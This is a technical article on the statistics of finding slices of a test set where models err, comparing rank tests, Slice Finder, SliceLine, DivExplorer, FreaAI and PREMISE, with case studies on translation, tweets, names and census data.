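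The table also shows that the tie correction is not enough. For "no idea", the corrected rank test gives a p-value of 2 in 10 million, while the exact figure is about 4 in 100,000, nearly 200 times larger. We would expect only 2.9 errors among 21 tweets. The number of errors can't go below zero but can go far above three, so its distribution has a long upper tail. The normal curve is symmetrical and makes that tail much too thin. A continuity correction helps but still leaves the p-value about 36 times too small.

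Standard rules for when to use the normal curve do not prevent this. An older version of SciPy's documentation restricts the normal approximation to groups of more than 20 items, and "no idea" has 21. The *Statistics.Test.MannWhitneyU* module in Brown's (2010) Haskell library uses exact values when both groups have at most 20 items and the normal curve if either is larger. The group outside a slice nearly always has thousands of items, so this library would use the curve even for a slice of two. Hipparchus uses the exact method only if there are no ties, so it would not use it for right/wrong scores.

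Unlike the missing tie correction, this error can change the order of the list. Suppose a word occurs in two tweets and the classifier gets both wrong. The corrected rank test gives a p-value of 0.0002, which puts the word ahead of "wouldn't" at 0.0009. But the exact chance of two errors in two tweets is 14% × 14%, or 0.02, which is weaker evidence than the exact 0.004 for "wouldn't". The word with two tweets still comes first without the tie correction. A list sorted this way can fill up with rare words whose tweets the classifier got wrong by chance.

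Exact calculations avoid the problem and take little compute for right/wrong scores. The program can use the binomial formula or, if the slice is a sizeable part of the test set, the formula for random deals that gave the p-value for the twelve film reviews. For graded scores, it can shuffle the labels. To save time, it could first use the normal curve to rank all the features, then shuffle only for those near the top.

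### Numeric features

For a numeric feature such as sentence length, GEval uses *Kendall's tau* instead of a cutoff. Tau measures how well the order of the items by length agrees with their order by score.

Suppose five sentences have 5, 8, 12, 20 and 30 words, and their GLEU scores are 0.60, 0.45, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Of the ten pairs they form, the longer sentence has the lower score in nine and the higher score in one (8 and 12 words). With no ties, tau is the number of pairs where the longer sentence scores higher minus the number where it scores lower, divided by the total number of pairs, which gives (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8. Tau would be −1 if every longer sentence scored lower and around zero if length made no difference. Of the 120 possible orders of five scores, ten give a tau at least this far from zero, so the two-sided p-value is 0.083.

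When there are ties, GEval uses the version called tau-b:

τ = (*C* − *D*) / √((*P* − *T*₁)(*P* − *T*₂)).

*C* is the number of pairs in which the two orders agree, and *D* is the number in which they disagree. *P* is the total number of pairs, and *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the numbers of pairs tied on the first and second quantity.

The Mann–Whitney test is a special case. If the feature is yes/no, two items that both have it or both lack it are tied on the feature. The remaining pairs have one item inside the slice and one outside, and these are the pairs that *U* counts. In the example with eight translations, the item with the feature scored higher in one pair and lower in 13, so *C* − *D* is −12, which equals 2*U* − *mn*. Graliński and colleagues cite this equivalence to justify putting words and numeric features in a single list.

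The argument is sound, but the code does not fully follow it. The code applies the tie correction and computes a two-sided p-value for numeric features, but it omits the correction and computes a one-sided p-value for words. Suppose a word and tweet length are equally associated with errors, both with a true z-value of 4. At 86% accuracy, the tool would report a p-value of about 0.008 for the word and 0.00006 for length, so length would appear much higher in the list.

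For each numeric feature, the tool also prints whether large or small values go with low scores, and the average score of the quarter of items with the most harmful values. The average helps because tau does not measure how much the score drops. Tau also captures only steady trends, so if a model does badly on both very short and very long sentences, the two trends can cancel and leave tau close to zero. Separate yes/no features for "very short" and "very long" would reveal the problem.

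### Comparing two models

The rank test also works on the differences between two models' scores. Graliński and colleagues used it this way to find the system that translated euros as pounds. That system, from the University of Edinburgh, had a BLEU score of 35.12 on the test set of a 2017 competition, while the system from the French laboratory LIUM scored 30.10. The researchers subtracted LIUM's score from Edinburgh's on each sentence and looked for features of the sentences where Edinburgh's system did worse relative to LIUM's.

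| Feature | Sentences | Average difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "euros" in the reference | 31 | −0.065 | 0.00001 |
| "Euro" in the German input | 31 | −0.053 | 0.00003 |
| "be" in the reference | 296 | +0.021 | 0.0004 |
| "Federal" in the reference | 12 | −0.053 | 0.0004 |
| "small" in the reference | 21 | −0.029 | 0.0008 |
| "$" in the output | 36 | −0.019 | 0.001 |

The paper labels the differences as BLEU, but the documentation shows the same numbers computed with GLEU. The currency error turned "100,000 euros" into "£100,000". Graliński and colleagues call it a potentially critical bug for a commercial translation service, though one that is easy to fix afterwards.

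Looking at single sentences is a much less efficient way to find the currency errors. Graliński and colleagues also list the sentences on which Edinburgh's system lost the most. In the first, the system wrote "Here's an overview" where the reference had "Here is an overview". The sentence about 100,000 euros is third, but most of the others near the top are harmless rewordings like the first. The test by feature separates the two kinds because the rewordings share few words, while the currency errors all involve the same word.

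The average difference for "be" is positive, so Edinburgh's system was better on those 296 sentences, but it gained less there than elsewhere. The rank test detects this smaller gain because it compares the slice with the other items. A developer deciding whether to release the new system should worry much more about "euros", where the system got worse. To find only losses, they can select the features with a negative average difference and test whether the differences within each slice tend to be below zero.

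A paired test suits this comparison because it removes the variation that comes from some sentences being harder than others. *NLPStatTest* (Zhu, Mak and colleagues, 2020) presents a toolkit that runs such tests on two systems' scores, including the signed-rank test. That test ranks the differences by size, ignoring the sign, and checks whether the negative ones have more of the high ranks than expected by chance. If both systems' scores have the same spread and a correlation of 0.8, pairing reduces the standard error of the average difference to 45% of what it would be with two separate sets of sentences. The organizers of the 2017 competition used an unpaired rank test for their human ratings because few sentences had ratings for both systems in a pair.

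### Items from the same document

All of these tests, paired or not, treat items as independent draws. Sentences from one news article are not independent, because they share a subject, a style and often the same rare words.

The word "castle" was the third-worst feature for the simple translation system. The 23 sentences with the word in the reference had an average GLEU score of 0.20, and the p-value was 0.00006. Several of the worst translations concern a dispute between castle clubs in the Bavarian town of Wolfratshausen. The system mistranslated the German word *Burgverein* ("castle club"), producing "Burgundy clubs". Graliński and colleagues ask whether the test set is at fault for containing so many sentences with this word.

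A standard formula shows how much such clustering can matter. If each document contributes *k* items to the slice and the scores of two items from the same document have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the slice's average grows by a factor of

1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*.

Suppose the 23 sentences came from four articles, about six from each, with a correlation of 0.3. The factor would be 2.5, so they would carry as much information as nine independent sentences. The z-value would drop from 3.8 to 2.4, and the p-value would rise from 0.00006 to about 0.008. That is still some evidence of a weakness, but in a list of thousands of words, many harmless ones would have a p-value that low by chance.

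The simplest remedy is to average the scores within each document and count each document as one item. For "castle", this would give four averages to compare with those of the other articles. A developer can also compare sentences with and without the word inside the same article. If the whole article is hard to translate, both groups will score badly, and "castle" only indicates which article a sentence came from. Both methods require knowing which document each item came from, so it is useful to record that in the results file.

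### Small p-values and large gains

A developer with limited time may care more about how much fixing a weakness would help than about how surprising it is. Graliński and colleagues define a feature's *expected improvement* as the average score of items without the feature minus the average score of all items. This is how much the overall score would rise if items with the feature did as well on average as the rest.

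For right/wrong scores, the expected improvement is the lift times the slice's share of the test set. Multiplying the lift by the support instead gives the improvement in number of tweets. "Though" has a lift of about 12 points and a support of 343 tweets, while "know" has a lift of about 5 points and a support of 767, so the expected improvement for each is 41 more correct answers. Their chi-squared p-values are very different, at 0.000000003 for "though" and 0.00025 for "know".

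They differ because the z-value grows with the lift times the square root of the support. Sorting by p-value is thus a compromise between sorting by lift, which ignores how many items a weakness affects, and sorting by expected improvement, which grows in proportion to that number. For "no idea", the lift is 38 points but the expected improvement is eight tweets.

Expected improvement doesn't account for chance. Suppose a word unrelated to the errors occurs in half of a test set of 10,000 tweets. The standard error of its lift is 0.7 points, so chance could easily give it an expected improvement of 35 tweets, nearly as much as "though". A common word with no effect can therefore appear near the top of the ranking. It makes sense to use p-values to remove the features that chance could easily explain and then sort the rest by expected improvement.

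The measure also assumes that a repair would bring the slice up to the level of the other items, which is often too optimistic. Tweets with "though" may be harder for people as well as models. A fault such as the missing quotation marks is easier to remove completely. Only reading the examples can show which kind of problem it is, and this reading is the last step of the procedure that Graliński and colleagues recommend.

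### Tweets and names

The other two case studies also concern systems from 2019 or earlier, so they illustrate the method, not the weaknesses of current models. The tweet classifier used ULMFiT, a technique for adapting a general language model to a classification task. Besides positive tweets with "not" and "sad", it also did poorly on those with "can't" (73% of 160 correct), "never" (67% of 81) and "but" (73% of 549). One hard case was "Don't hate physics. it is lovely."

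"Though" behaves differently from these words. Of the 343 tweets that contain it, 72 are positive, and the classifier got 67% of them right. It got about 76% of the 271 negative ones right, which is also well below 86%. So the classifier makes more errors on both positive and negative tweets that contain "though", as we would expect if the difficulty is deciding which half of the sentence matters. Graliński and colleagues also retrained the classifier with extra "though" tweets, which raised its overall accuracy slightly.

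The third system is the name finder, FLAIR, which labels people, places, organizations and miscellaneous names such as nationalities. It performed poorly on sentences with several ordinary words that can be part of a name. Its F1 score was 0.50 on the 35 sentences with "DIVISION", 0.55 on the 17 with "League" and 0.62 on the 25 with "National". In the headline "German Santa in bank nearly gets arrested", it labelled "German Santa" as one miscellaneous name instead of a nationality and a person. It also confused places with organizations, as when it labelled the sports team "United States III" as a place.

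Some of the weaknesses pointed to problems in the data. The model scored 0.75 on the four sentences with "Pope", and Graliński and colleagues found that the annotators had not treated titles consistently in the training and test sets. Reading even these few sentences was enough to find the inconsistency.

Combining features can also locate errors more precisely. FLAIR labelled the first two words of 45 sentences as a miscellaneous name, and the average score on these sentences was 0.29. Of the 45, 35 also contained a word in capitals, and their average was only 0.10. These averages imply a score of about 0.95 on the other ten, which is better than the system's overall result. The label at the start of a sentence was therefore associated with low scores only when the sentence also contained a word in capitals. A search that tests one feature at a time would miss this.

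## Searching combinations of features

A combination of features can have a high error rate even when each feature alone has a much lower one. Suppose a model answers 2,000 questions about pictures. The words "how" and "many" each occur in 400 of them, and 100 questions contain both. The model gets 51% of those 100 wrong, but only 15% of the questions with just one of the two words. The error rate on all questions with "how" is therefore 24%, as is the rate on all questions with "many". The pair has a lift of 36 points, compared with 9 for each word.

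Testing every combination is rarely possible. *SliceLine* (Sagadeeva and Boehm, 2021) uses a census table of 32,561 people with 14 columns, such as age and marital status. Grouping the numbers into ranges leaves 162 different values across the columns. A slice fixes the value of one or more columns, so if the values were spread evenly over the columns, there would be about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ possible slices. Almost all of them would be empty, because each person belongs to only 2¹⁴ − 1 = 16,383 slices. At most 533 million slices therefore contain anyone, and far fewer contain enough people to test. A search method has to find those without going through the rest.

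### Slice Finder

Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, describe Slice Finder, a program that looks for large slices with a high loss and a simple description. It calls a slice "problematic" if

- its effect size is at least a threshold *T* that the user chooses,
- its average loss is significantly higher than that of the other items, and
- no simpler slice, made from only some of its conditions, already meets the first two requirements.

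For significance, Slice Finder uses *Welch's t-test*, which compares two averages without assuming that the groups have the same size or spread:

*t* = (*μ*₁ − *μ*₂) / √(*σ*₁²/*n*₁ + *σ*₂²/*n*₂).

Here *μ* is the average loss, *σ*² the variance of the losses and *n* the number of items, inside the slice (1) and outside it (2). The effect size leaves out the numbers of items:

effect size = √2 × (*μ*₁ − *μ*₂) / √(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²).

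An effect size of 1 means the averages differ by one standard deviation. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The word "though", with its lift of 12 points, has an effect size of only 0.3 if we count each wrong tweet as a loss of 1. Chung and colleagues mostly set *T* to 0.4, which would exclude it. The word would reach that threshold if the classifier got about 30% of the "though" tweets wrong instead of 26%.

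Slice Finder lists slices with fewer conditions first. Among slices with the same number of conditions, it puts larger ones first and uses the effect size only to break ties. The search follows the same order. It computes the effect size of every slice with one condition, tests those above *T* for significance, and reports the ones that pass. It combines only the remaining slices to form slices with two conditions, then three, and stops when it has found as many slices as the user asked for.

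The table shows this search on the invented picture questions, with *T* = 0.4 and a blurred picture as an additional feature. For simplicity, the search covers only slices where a feature is present.

| Slice | Questions | Error rate inside | Error rate outside | Effect size | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blurred | 200 | 60% | 12% | 1.15 | report |
| "how" | 400 | 24% | 15% | 0.23 | combine |
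| "many" | 400 | 24% | 15% | 0.23 | combine |
| "how" and "many" | 100 | 51% | 15% | 0.83 | report |

Both reported slices are clearly significant, with *t* at 13.5 and 7.1. Three features allow seven slices, and the search examined four. It skipped the other three because they all include "blurred", which it had already reported. (Slice Finder also adjusts for the number of tests, with a method called alpha-investing.)

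Chung and colleagues also built a variant that uses a *decision tree*. The tree splits the items in two by the condition that best separates right answers from wrong ones, then splits each part again, and every branch is a slice. It can choose its own cutoffs for numbers such as age, and it is fast when a few splits are enough. But its branches never overlap, so if the first split is on "blurred", the tree can find "how many" only among the sharp pictures, as the slice "not blurred, 'how' and 'many'".

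They ran both versions on a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. These are some of the top slices:

| Search | Slice | People | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | married | 14,065 | 0.58 |
| level by level | husband | 12,463 | 0.52 |
| level by level | wife | 1,406 | 0.46 |
| level by level | capital gain of 3,103 | 94 | 0.87 |
| tree | not married, capital gain from 7,298 to 8,613, education level below 13 | 7 | 0.58 |
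| tree | not married, education level 13 or more, age under 28, capital loss above 2,231, and other conditions | 5 | 1.07 |

The slice of married people is large and easy to understand. One likely reason for its high loss is that married people's incomes are split more evenly above and below $50,000, which makes them harder for any model to predict.

The tree's small slices are much less convincing. For this comparison, Chung and colleagues treated every slice as significant. If the losses vary as much inside the seven-person slice as outside it, *t* is about 1.5 and the one-sided p-value is about 0.09. That is weak evidence even for a slice that someone had suspected in advance.

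The level-by-level list almost certainly contains one finding three times, as "married", "husband" and "wife", since the husbands and wives together number 13,869, nearly as many as the married people. Slice Finder removes a slice only if a simpler version of the same description is already on the list, so it keeps slices that contain the same people but are described differently.

Its rule against extending a reported slice can also hide the worst errors. After reporting the slice of married people, the program never checks married people with doctorates, even if the model is wrong about all of them. Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis (2021), in *Identifying Biased Subgroups in Ranking and Classification*, object that we can't infer the error rates of subgroups from the rate of the whole group, since they may be higher or lower. Sagadeeva and Boehm make a similar objection. Others have kept the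 rule because it saves so much work. *AutoSlicer* (2022) uses it, drops slices below a minimum size, and first extends the slices that seem most likely to contain a significant one.

### SliceLine

SliceLine drops the rule and gives every slice a score that combines its error rate with its size:

score = *α* × (*e*ₛ/*e* − 1) − (1 − *α*) × (*n*/*m* − 1).

In this formula, *e*ₛ is the average error in the slice, *e* is the average error over all items, *n* is the number of items and *m* is the number in the slice. The first term raises the score of slices with high average error, and the second lowers the score of small slices. The whole test set scores zero, and SliceLine returns the highest-scoring slices above zero.

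The weight *α* determines how small a slice can be and still score above zero. A slice with twice the overall error rate must contain more than 5% of the items at *α* = 0.95, and more than 1% at *α* = 0.99. In a test set of 20,000 tweets, "though" would score −2.1 at *α* = 0.95 and 0.2 at *α* = 0.99. A developer who cares about rare inputs therefore needs a weight very close to 1.

Sagadeeva and Boehm describe *α* = 0.5 as a balanced setting, but no slice can score above zero there. A slice with a tenth of the items can have at most ten times the overall error rate, even if it contains every error, so the penalty is always at least as large as the reward. Their experiments mostly use 0.95. With that weight, the picture questions give these scores:

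| Slice | Questions | Errors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| blurred | 200 | 120 | 1.99 |
| "how" and "many" | 100 | 51 | 0.98 |
| "how" | 400 | 96 | 0.21 |
| blurred and "how" | 40 | 24 | −0.01 |

SliceLine can discard most combinations without counting anything in the data. Adding a condition to a slice may raise or lower its error rate, but it can never increase the number of items or errors. SliceLine therefore uses the sizes and error counts of the simpler slices that make up a combination to compute the best score the combination could have. It drops the combination if that score is zero or less, or no better than the lowest score on the current list of top slices.

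For example, suppose the word "mirror" occurs in 50 of the 2,000 questions, five of them wrong, and the minimum support is 32 questions. A combination that includes "mirror" can then have at most five errors in 32 questions, or 15.6%. This is below the overall error rate of 16.8%, so SliceLine can drop all such combinations without counting their errors. It cannot do the same for "blurred and 'how'". The two parts have 120 and 96 errors, so the combination could consist of 96 questions, all wrong, which would score 3.7. SliceLine has to count the actual questions and errors, which give a score just below zero.

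With these bounds, SliceLine is guaranteed to find the slices with the highest scores, whereas Slice Finder is not. On the census table, it always finished within 68 seconds. A table of 192 million advertising records had nearly 76 million different values, but only 209 of them occurred in at least 1% of the records. The search then reached combinations of six conditions in under 45 minutes on a cluster of 13 computers. The bounds are less effective when many columns are strongly correlated, because even long combinations match many records. On three such datasets, Sagadeeva and Boehm had to stop at three or four conditions, so the guarantee there covers only combinations up to that length.

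SliceLine ranks slices without a significance test. Instead, it requires each slice to have a minimum support (number of items), by default 32 or 1% of the test set, whichever is larger. Sagadeeva and Boehm argue that this minimum, together with a short list of results that a person inspects, makes false discoveries unlikely. The Python package sliceline lowers the default to 10 items, which does not ensure statistical significance, although the package describes it as doing so. If a model has an error rate of 14%, ten items picked at random have a 4% chance of containing four or more errors, and a search may look at thousands of slices of that size.

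Repantis and colleagues ran SliceLine on Claude Haiku 4.5's answers to 115 questions from LongBench v2, a benchmark about long documents. The model got 51% of them wrong. SliceLine found a slice with a 93% error rate, containing questions that shared many words with a relatively short document that had few names. But when the researchers tested 41 properties of the questions with shuffled labels, none had a lift distinguishable from chance. This shows that a 93% error rate at the top of SliceLine's list is not enough to establish a real weakness. The slice could still be real, because the two methods used different candidates and a test on so few questions would miss many real weaknesses.

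### DivExplorer and FreaAI

DivExplorer lists every combination above a minimum support, whatever its error rate. Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis (*Looking for Trouble*) built it on *frequent-itemset mining*, a set of methods originally used to find products that shoppers often buy together. The program counts errors while collecting the combinations and can process 100,000 of them in about a dozen seconds.

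Pastor and colleagues tried their method on COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. The false-positive rate, the share of people labelled high-risk among those who did not reoffend, was 9% overall but 68% for men under 25 with more than three earlier offences. The results also show why a search should continue inside slices it has already reported. The rate was 15% for African-American men. Among these men, it was 27% for those with more than three earlier offences and 10% for those with none. They call a condition that brings the rate back towards the overall one, such as having no earlier offences, "corrective". Slice Finder could not discover such a condition inside a slice it had already reported.

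DivExplorer shows which conditions matter in a combination by using *Shapley values*, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It adds the conditions one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each one makes. In the picture questions, the error rate for "blurred and 'how'" is 43.2 points above the overall rate. Adding "how" first raises the rate by 7.2 points, and adding it after "blurred" changes nothing, so its share is the average, 3.6 points. The share for "blurred" is the remaining 39.6 points. For the young men in the COMPAS data, age and earlier offences have similar shares, and being male contributes little.

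*FreaAI* (Ackerman, Raz and Zalmanovici, 2021) fits a small decision tree to every set of one, two or three features and keeps the branches with many errors. Slices from different trees can overlap, which avoids one drawback of a single large tree. FreaAI then tests each slice with the *hypergeometric* distribution, the formula for random deals used for the twelve film reviews.

One of their examples comes from a set of 300 German loan applications, of which a model classified 230 correctly. In a slice of 21 applications, 14 were correct where we would expect 16.1, and the p-value is 0.193. Ackerman and colleagues add that a slice twice as large with the same accuracy would have a p-value of about 0.04 and be significant. The formula actually gives 0.076 for 28 or fewer correct out of 42. (The chance of 27 or fewer is 0.036, which may be where their figure comes from.)

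On the same 300 applications, the trees produced 639 candidate slices, and 185 of them had p-values below 0.05. There were only 70 errors, so many of these slices must share errors. The p-values are also too small, because the trees chose their cutoffs by looking at the errors. Ackerman and colleagues had not yet corrected for the number of tests and call the p-value an "initial sanity check". Using it to discard slices is reasonable, but a slice that passes needs a further check.

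### PREMISE and redundant slices

Searches produce redundant slices because they can combine a condition that makes no difference with one that does. In the test with linked tables, the error rate was 65% on questions that needed a long chain of lookups, and 57.5% on the subset of those questions whose tables were written out as running text. The subset looks like a separate weakness because its error rate was 28 points higher than the rate on all the other questions, but the extra condition went with a slightly lower error rate. DivExplorer's package can remove such slices by dropping a combination if a simpler version of it has nearly the same error rate.

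*Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors* (Hedderich, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) introduces PREMISE, a method for text that treats each word as a feature and chooses the whole set of slices together. It follows the *minimum description length* principle, under which the best description is the one that compresses the data most. For example, if someone already knows which questions the model got wrong, a word pattern that occurs mostly in those questions shortens the message needed to tell them which words occur in which questions.

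Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions wrong, and "how many" occurs in 20 questions, 18 of them wrong. Without using the errors, specifying the 20 questions takes

log₂ C(100, 20) = 68.9 bits.

If we specify 18 of the 50 wrong questions and 2 of the 50 right ones, it takes

log₂ C(50, 18) + log₂ C(50, 2) = 44.0 + 10.3 = 54.3 bits.

The saving is 14.6 bits. If the phrase occurred in ten wrong and ten right questions, the saving would be only 2.3 bits.

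The message also has to describe the patterns themselves. With a vocabulary of 2,429 words, naming one word takes about 11 bits, so a pattern has to save more bits than its description uses. This requirement limits redundancy. Once the set contains "how many", a second pattern such as "how many are" covers mostly the same questions, so it saves few additional bits but still needs a full description.

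PREMISE builds the set of patterns one change at a time. In each round, it considers adding a word or a pair of words, extending a pattern by a word, or merging two patterns, and it makes the change that shortens the message most. It stops when no change would shorten the message further. Two words that always occur together can shorten the message even if they are unrelated to the errors, so a pattern must also pass an exact test of association with the errors, with a p-value below 0.01. This search is not guaranteed to find the best set.

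A pattern can also contain alternatives. One of the patterns is "what" together with exactly one of "color", "colors" and "colour". This avoids three near-duplicate slices and can reveal a weakness when each spelling is too rare to test by itself. To limit the number of alternatives, PREMISE considers only words that seldom occur in the same question and have similar meanings according to a separate language resource.

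Hedderich and colleagues applied it to two older systems that answer questions about images. The first, Visual7W, was right on 54% of its multiple-choice questions. PREMISE found 29 patterns associated with its errors, including these:

| Pattern | Example question |
|---|---|
| "how", "many" | how many elephants are there |
| "what", and "color", "colors" or "colour" | what color is the bench |
| "on", "top", "of" | what is on the top of the cake |
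| "what", "does", and "say", "like", "think", "know" or "want" | what does the sign say |

The patterns in Visual7W's errors point to trouble with counting, colours, positions and reading signs. The patterns for LXMERT, a newer system, still included "how many" but not colours or positions, which suggests that it handled those two better. A decision tree trained on Visual7W's errors produced 4,309 patterns, too many to read.

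PREMISE also finds patterns associated with right answers, and some of these expose faults in the test. The answer to questions about who took a photo is nearly always "photographer", so they are easier than they look. For questions about the time on a clock, the expected answer was usually a marker for "unknown word", because the system's vocabulary was too small to contain the real answer. Visual7W got credit for giving that marker.

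The third system finds names in text. Its F1 score was 0.93 on news articles like those it was trained on and 0.61 on a more varied collection. PREMISE described the errors with 190 patterns. Anchors, a method that explains one prediction at a time, produced 4,100, many of which were long and specific to a single sentence. PREMISE took at most four hours on an ordinary computer, while Anchors took several days on a graphics processor. Some patterns again concerned the data. "God", "Jesus" and "Samuel" appeared because the collection included Bible passages in which nobody had labelled the names. Other patterns, such as "Wall Street", reflected different labelling rules. Retraining the system on sentences containing the top patterns improved its score.

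Hedderich and colleagues left Slice Finder out of their comparison because it did not complete a single run within 12 hours. The Slice Finder paper had tested the method on tables with fewer than 50 columns. The Visual7W vocabulary alone allows 2.9 million pairs of words, and almost no single word has a large enough effect to keep the search from moving on to pairs.

### Recent methods and which one to choose

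Newer tools still search level by level but change the features or how people use the results. HiBug2, by Chen and colleagues, combines its visual tags level by level and stops extending a combination once too few images match it. *Divisi* (Sivaraman, Li and Perer, 2025) searches approximately so that it can handle tables with hundreds or thousands of columns. The user can re-rank the slices by error rate or size and see on a map which ones overlap. Thirteen data scientists tried it and particularly valued finding important variables they had not expected. Sivaraman and colleagues also used it on prompts that lead language models to give unsafe answers.

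*BehaviorBox* looks for kinds of text on which one language model does better than another, because generated text is often hard to mark as simply right or wrong. For images, *CB-SLICE* (2026) is designed to report several small, uniform slices rather than one broad one. If a classifier has trouble with blond men, CB-SLICE may report young men and men with rosy cheeks separately. Slice Finder, by contrast, favors large slices. Narrow slices show more clearly what to fix, but each contains fewer items and so provides weaker evidence.

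Sivaraman and colleagues note that there is no agreed best method. For a table with up to a few dozen columns, DivExplorer is a good place to start, because it shows every slice above a chosen minimum size and how much each condition contributes. SliceLine is better for very large tables or when a developer wants a short ranking. With either tool, the developer should base the minimum size on the rarest weakness that would matter, and check the top slices with a separate test.

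For text, it makes sense to test single words first, which takes only minutes, and then to run PREMISE. *Understanding and Mitigating Classification Errors Through Interpretable Token Patterns* (Hedderich, Klakow and colleagues, 2023) provides a Python library for it, PyPremise. PREMISE needs right/wrong scores, so a developer with graded scores has to set a cutoff.

Small test sets cannot support a broad search, because too few items share several features. The developer does better to use exact p-values to test single features and a few pairs they already had reason to suspect. They can then collect more items for any combination on which the model seems to do poorly.

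## How many comparisons produce false slices

A feature that has no association with the errors still gets a p-value below 0.05 about one time in twenty. Chung and colleagues calculate that across eight independent tests of such features, the chance that all eight p-values stay above 0.05 is 0.95⁸, or 66%, so the chance of at least one false slice is 34%.

For a long list, the expected number of false slices is more useful to know. It equals the number of harmless features times the threshold. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026), a study of automatic edits to prompts, gives the example of 60 tests at 0.05, which should produce about three false positives.

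| Harmless features tested | Expected below 0.05 | Chance of at least one | Expected below 0.001 | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4 | 34% | 0.008 | 0.8% |
| 60 | 3 | 95% | 0.06 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 50 | over 99.9% | 1 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 250 | over 99.9% | 5 | 99% |

With 5,000 harmless words, the smallest p-value is typically about 0.00014.

These numbers are right only if the p-values are. Exact p-values for small slices tend to be too large, but the normal approximation gives rare words p-values that are far too small. Among 1,000 harmless words that each occur in two tweets, it would give about 20 words a p-value of 0.0002, when we should expect only 0.2 words to have one that low.

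The table's percentages also assume independent tests, but the expected numbers do not, because, as Repantis and colleagues point out, the expected number is the sum of each feature's own chance of passing, however much the features overlap. Twenty independent harmless words have a 64% chance of producing at least one false slice at 0.05. If the twenty words always occur in the same tweets, because people keep reposting one joke, there is a 5% chance that all twenty pass and a 95% chance that none do. The expected number is one in both cases. Several related words near the top of a list may therefore come from a single chance result.

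### Small slices at the top of the list

If a developer sorts features by accuracy instead of p-value, rare features fill the top of the list because accuracy varies more by chance in small slices. The standard error of a slice's accuracy is √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*m*), where *a* is the model's accuracy and *m* is the number of items in the slice. The following table applies this formula to a model with 86% accuracy and 1,000 equally common harmless words.

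| Tweets containing each word | Standard error (points) | Words with accuracy of 65% or worse |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15.5 | 147 |
| 10 | 11.0 | 40 |
| 20 | 7.8 | 15 |
| 50 | 4.9 | 0.08 |

So about 15 of 1,000 harmless words that occur 20 times each will have a measured accuracy of 65% or lower. About 51 will fall below "though", whose accuracy of 74% is measured on 343 tweets and almost certainly reflects a real weakness. A developer reading a list sorted from lowest accuracy to highest would have to go through those 51 words before reaching "though". The problem is worse in real text because it contains far more rare words than common ones.

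*The Most Dangerous Equation* (Wainer, 2007) describes an expensive version of this mistake. In the 1990s, American foundations began paying for large schools to be split up, partly because small schools were common among those with the best results. Wainer and a colleague examined fifth-grade scores at 1,662 schools in Pennsylvania. Six of the 50 best schools were among the smallest 3%, where we would expect one or two. But nine of the 50 worst were too, because small schools had more variable averages. Overall, scores hardly changed with school size.

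A developer looking for weaknesses sees only the words with the lowest accuracy. About 49 of the 1,000 words that occur 20 times would have an accuracy of 100%, and the developer would not conclude that those words help the model.

Setting a minimum support removes the worst cases, and sorting by exact p-value ranks "though" above the rare words again. But neither step changes how many harmless features in a long list pass a given p-value threshold.

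### Why a selected gap is exaggerated

The lift measured in a slice is the true lift plus some luck, good or bad. Picking the slices with the largest measured lifts favours those where luck made the model look worse. This exaggerates real weaknesses and creates false ones.

Suppose 1,000 words each occur in 20 tweets. For 950 of the words, the model has an error rate of 14% on tweets containing the word. For the other 50, the error rate is 24%, a true lift of 10 points. The developer keeps every word with at least seven errors in its 20 tweets.

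| | Words | Words kept | Error rate in the test set | Error rate on new tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 950 | 15 | 37% | 14% |
| Real weakness | 50 | 9 | 39% | 24% |

The real weaknesses on this list seem to have a lift of 25 points, two and a half times their true lift. All 24 words together average a lift of 23 points in the test set, but would average only about 4 on new tweets. The developer also misses 41 of the 50 real weaknesses.

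Selection exaggerates the lift most for slices that barely make the list, and the exaggeration shrinks as the support grows. For "though", the lift is about 12 points with a standard error of about 2, so selection can't have added much to it.

Repantis and colleagues saw a large gap in error rates almost disappear on LongBench v2, a benchmark of questions about long documents. In an analysis separate from the one with 41 properties, they split Claude Haiku 4.5's 115 answers into a discovery set of 57 and a holdout set of 58, and tested 34 properties of the questions. For 20 of the 34, the error rates in the discovery set with and without the property differed by at least 10 points.

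The 20 gaps of at least 10 points are weak evidence that the model has many weaknesses. The overall error rate was 51%, and with so few questions the standard error of a gap is at least 13 points. Chance alone would produce a gap of 10 points or more about half the time, or for about 17 of the 34 properties. On the holdout set, only three of the 20 properties again had a gap of at least 10 points in the same direction, compared with about five expected by chance.

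Only one of the 20 had an uncorrected p-value below 0.05, though 34 harmless properties would produce 1.7 such results on average by chance. That property was a high density of names, with a p-value of 0.00825. This would be good evidence if someone had suspected the property in advance, but 34 independent tests have a 25% chance of producing at least one p-value that small. The gap was 36 points in the discovery set and 5 points in the holdout set.

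This slice also had fewer errors than the other questions, which the test could detect because it was two-sided. A developer who looked only at the size of the gap would have tried to fix something the model seemed to do well. The result also means that the model seemed to do worse when there were few names, and "few names" is one of the three conditions in the slice with a 93% error rate that SliceLine reported for the same benchmark.

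Names could still make a difference, even though the gap shrank. The holdout gap also has a standard error of about 13 points, so a moderate true gap would fit the data. A measured gap can also shrink when the weakness is real. In the test with linked tables, where the researchers had deliberately made some questions harder, the six properties that passed the first check had an average gap of 46 points in the discovery set and 34 in the holdout set.

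### Does a ranking need correction?

Graliński and colleagues don't correct their p-values because they use them only for ranking, and the standard corrections would not change the order. Bonferroni, the simplest, multiplies every p-value by the number of tests, so with 5,000 tests 0.000001 becomes 0.005 and 0.000002 becomes 0.01. A developer who plans to read examples for the top ten features will read the same examples with or without the correction. A false lead wastes a few minutes of their time, but following a real one can be as valuable as finding the broken quotation marks in the translation system.

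But some features will rank at the top even when none of them marks a real weakness, and the ranking doesn't show how far down a developer should read. To decide where to stop, the developer needs to know how many harmless features would have p-values as small as the ones observed. The next table gives this number for four words from the tweet classifier, assuming a search of 5,000 words and an overall accuracy of 86%.

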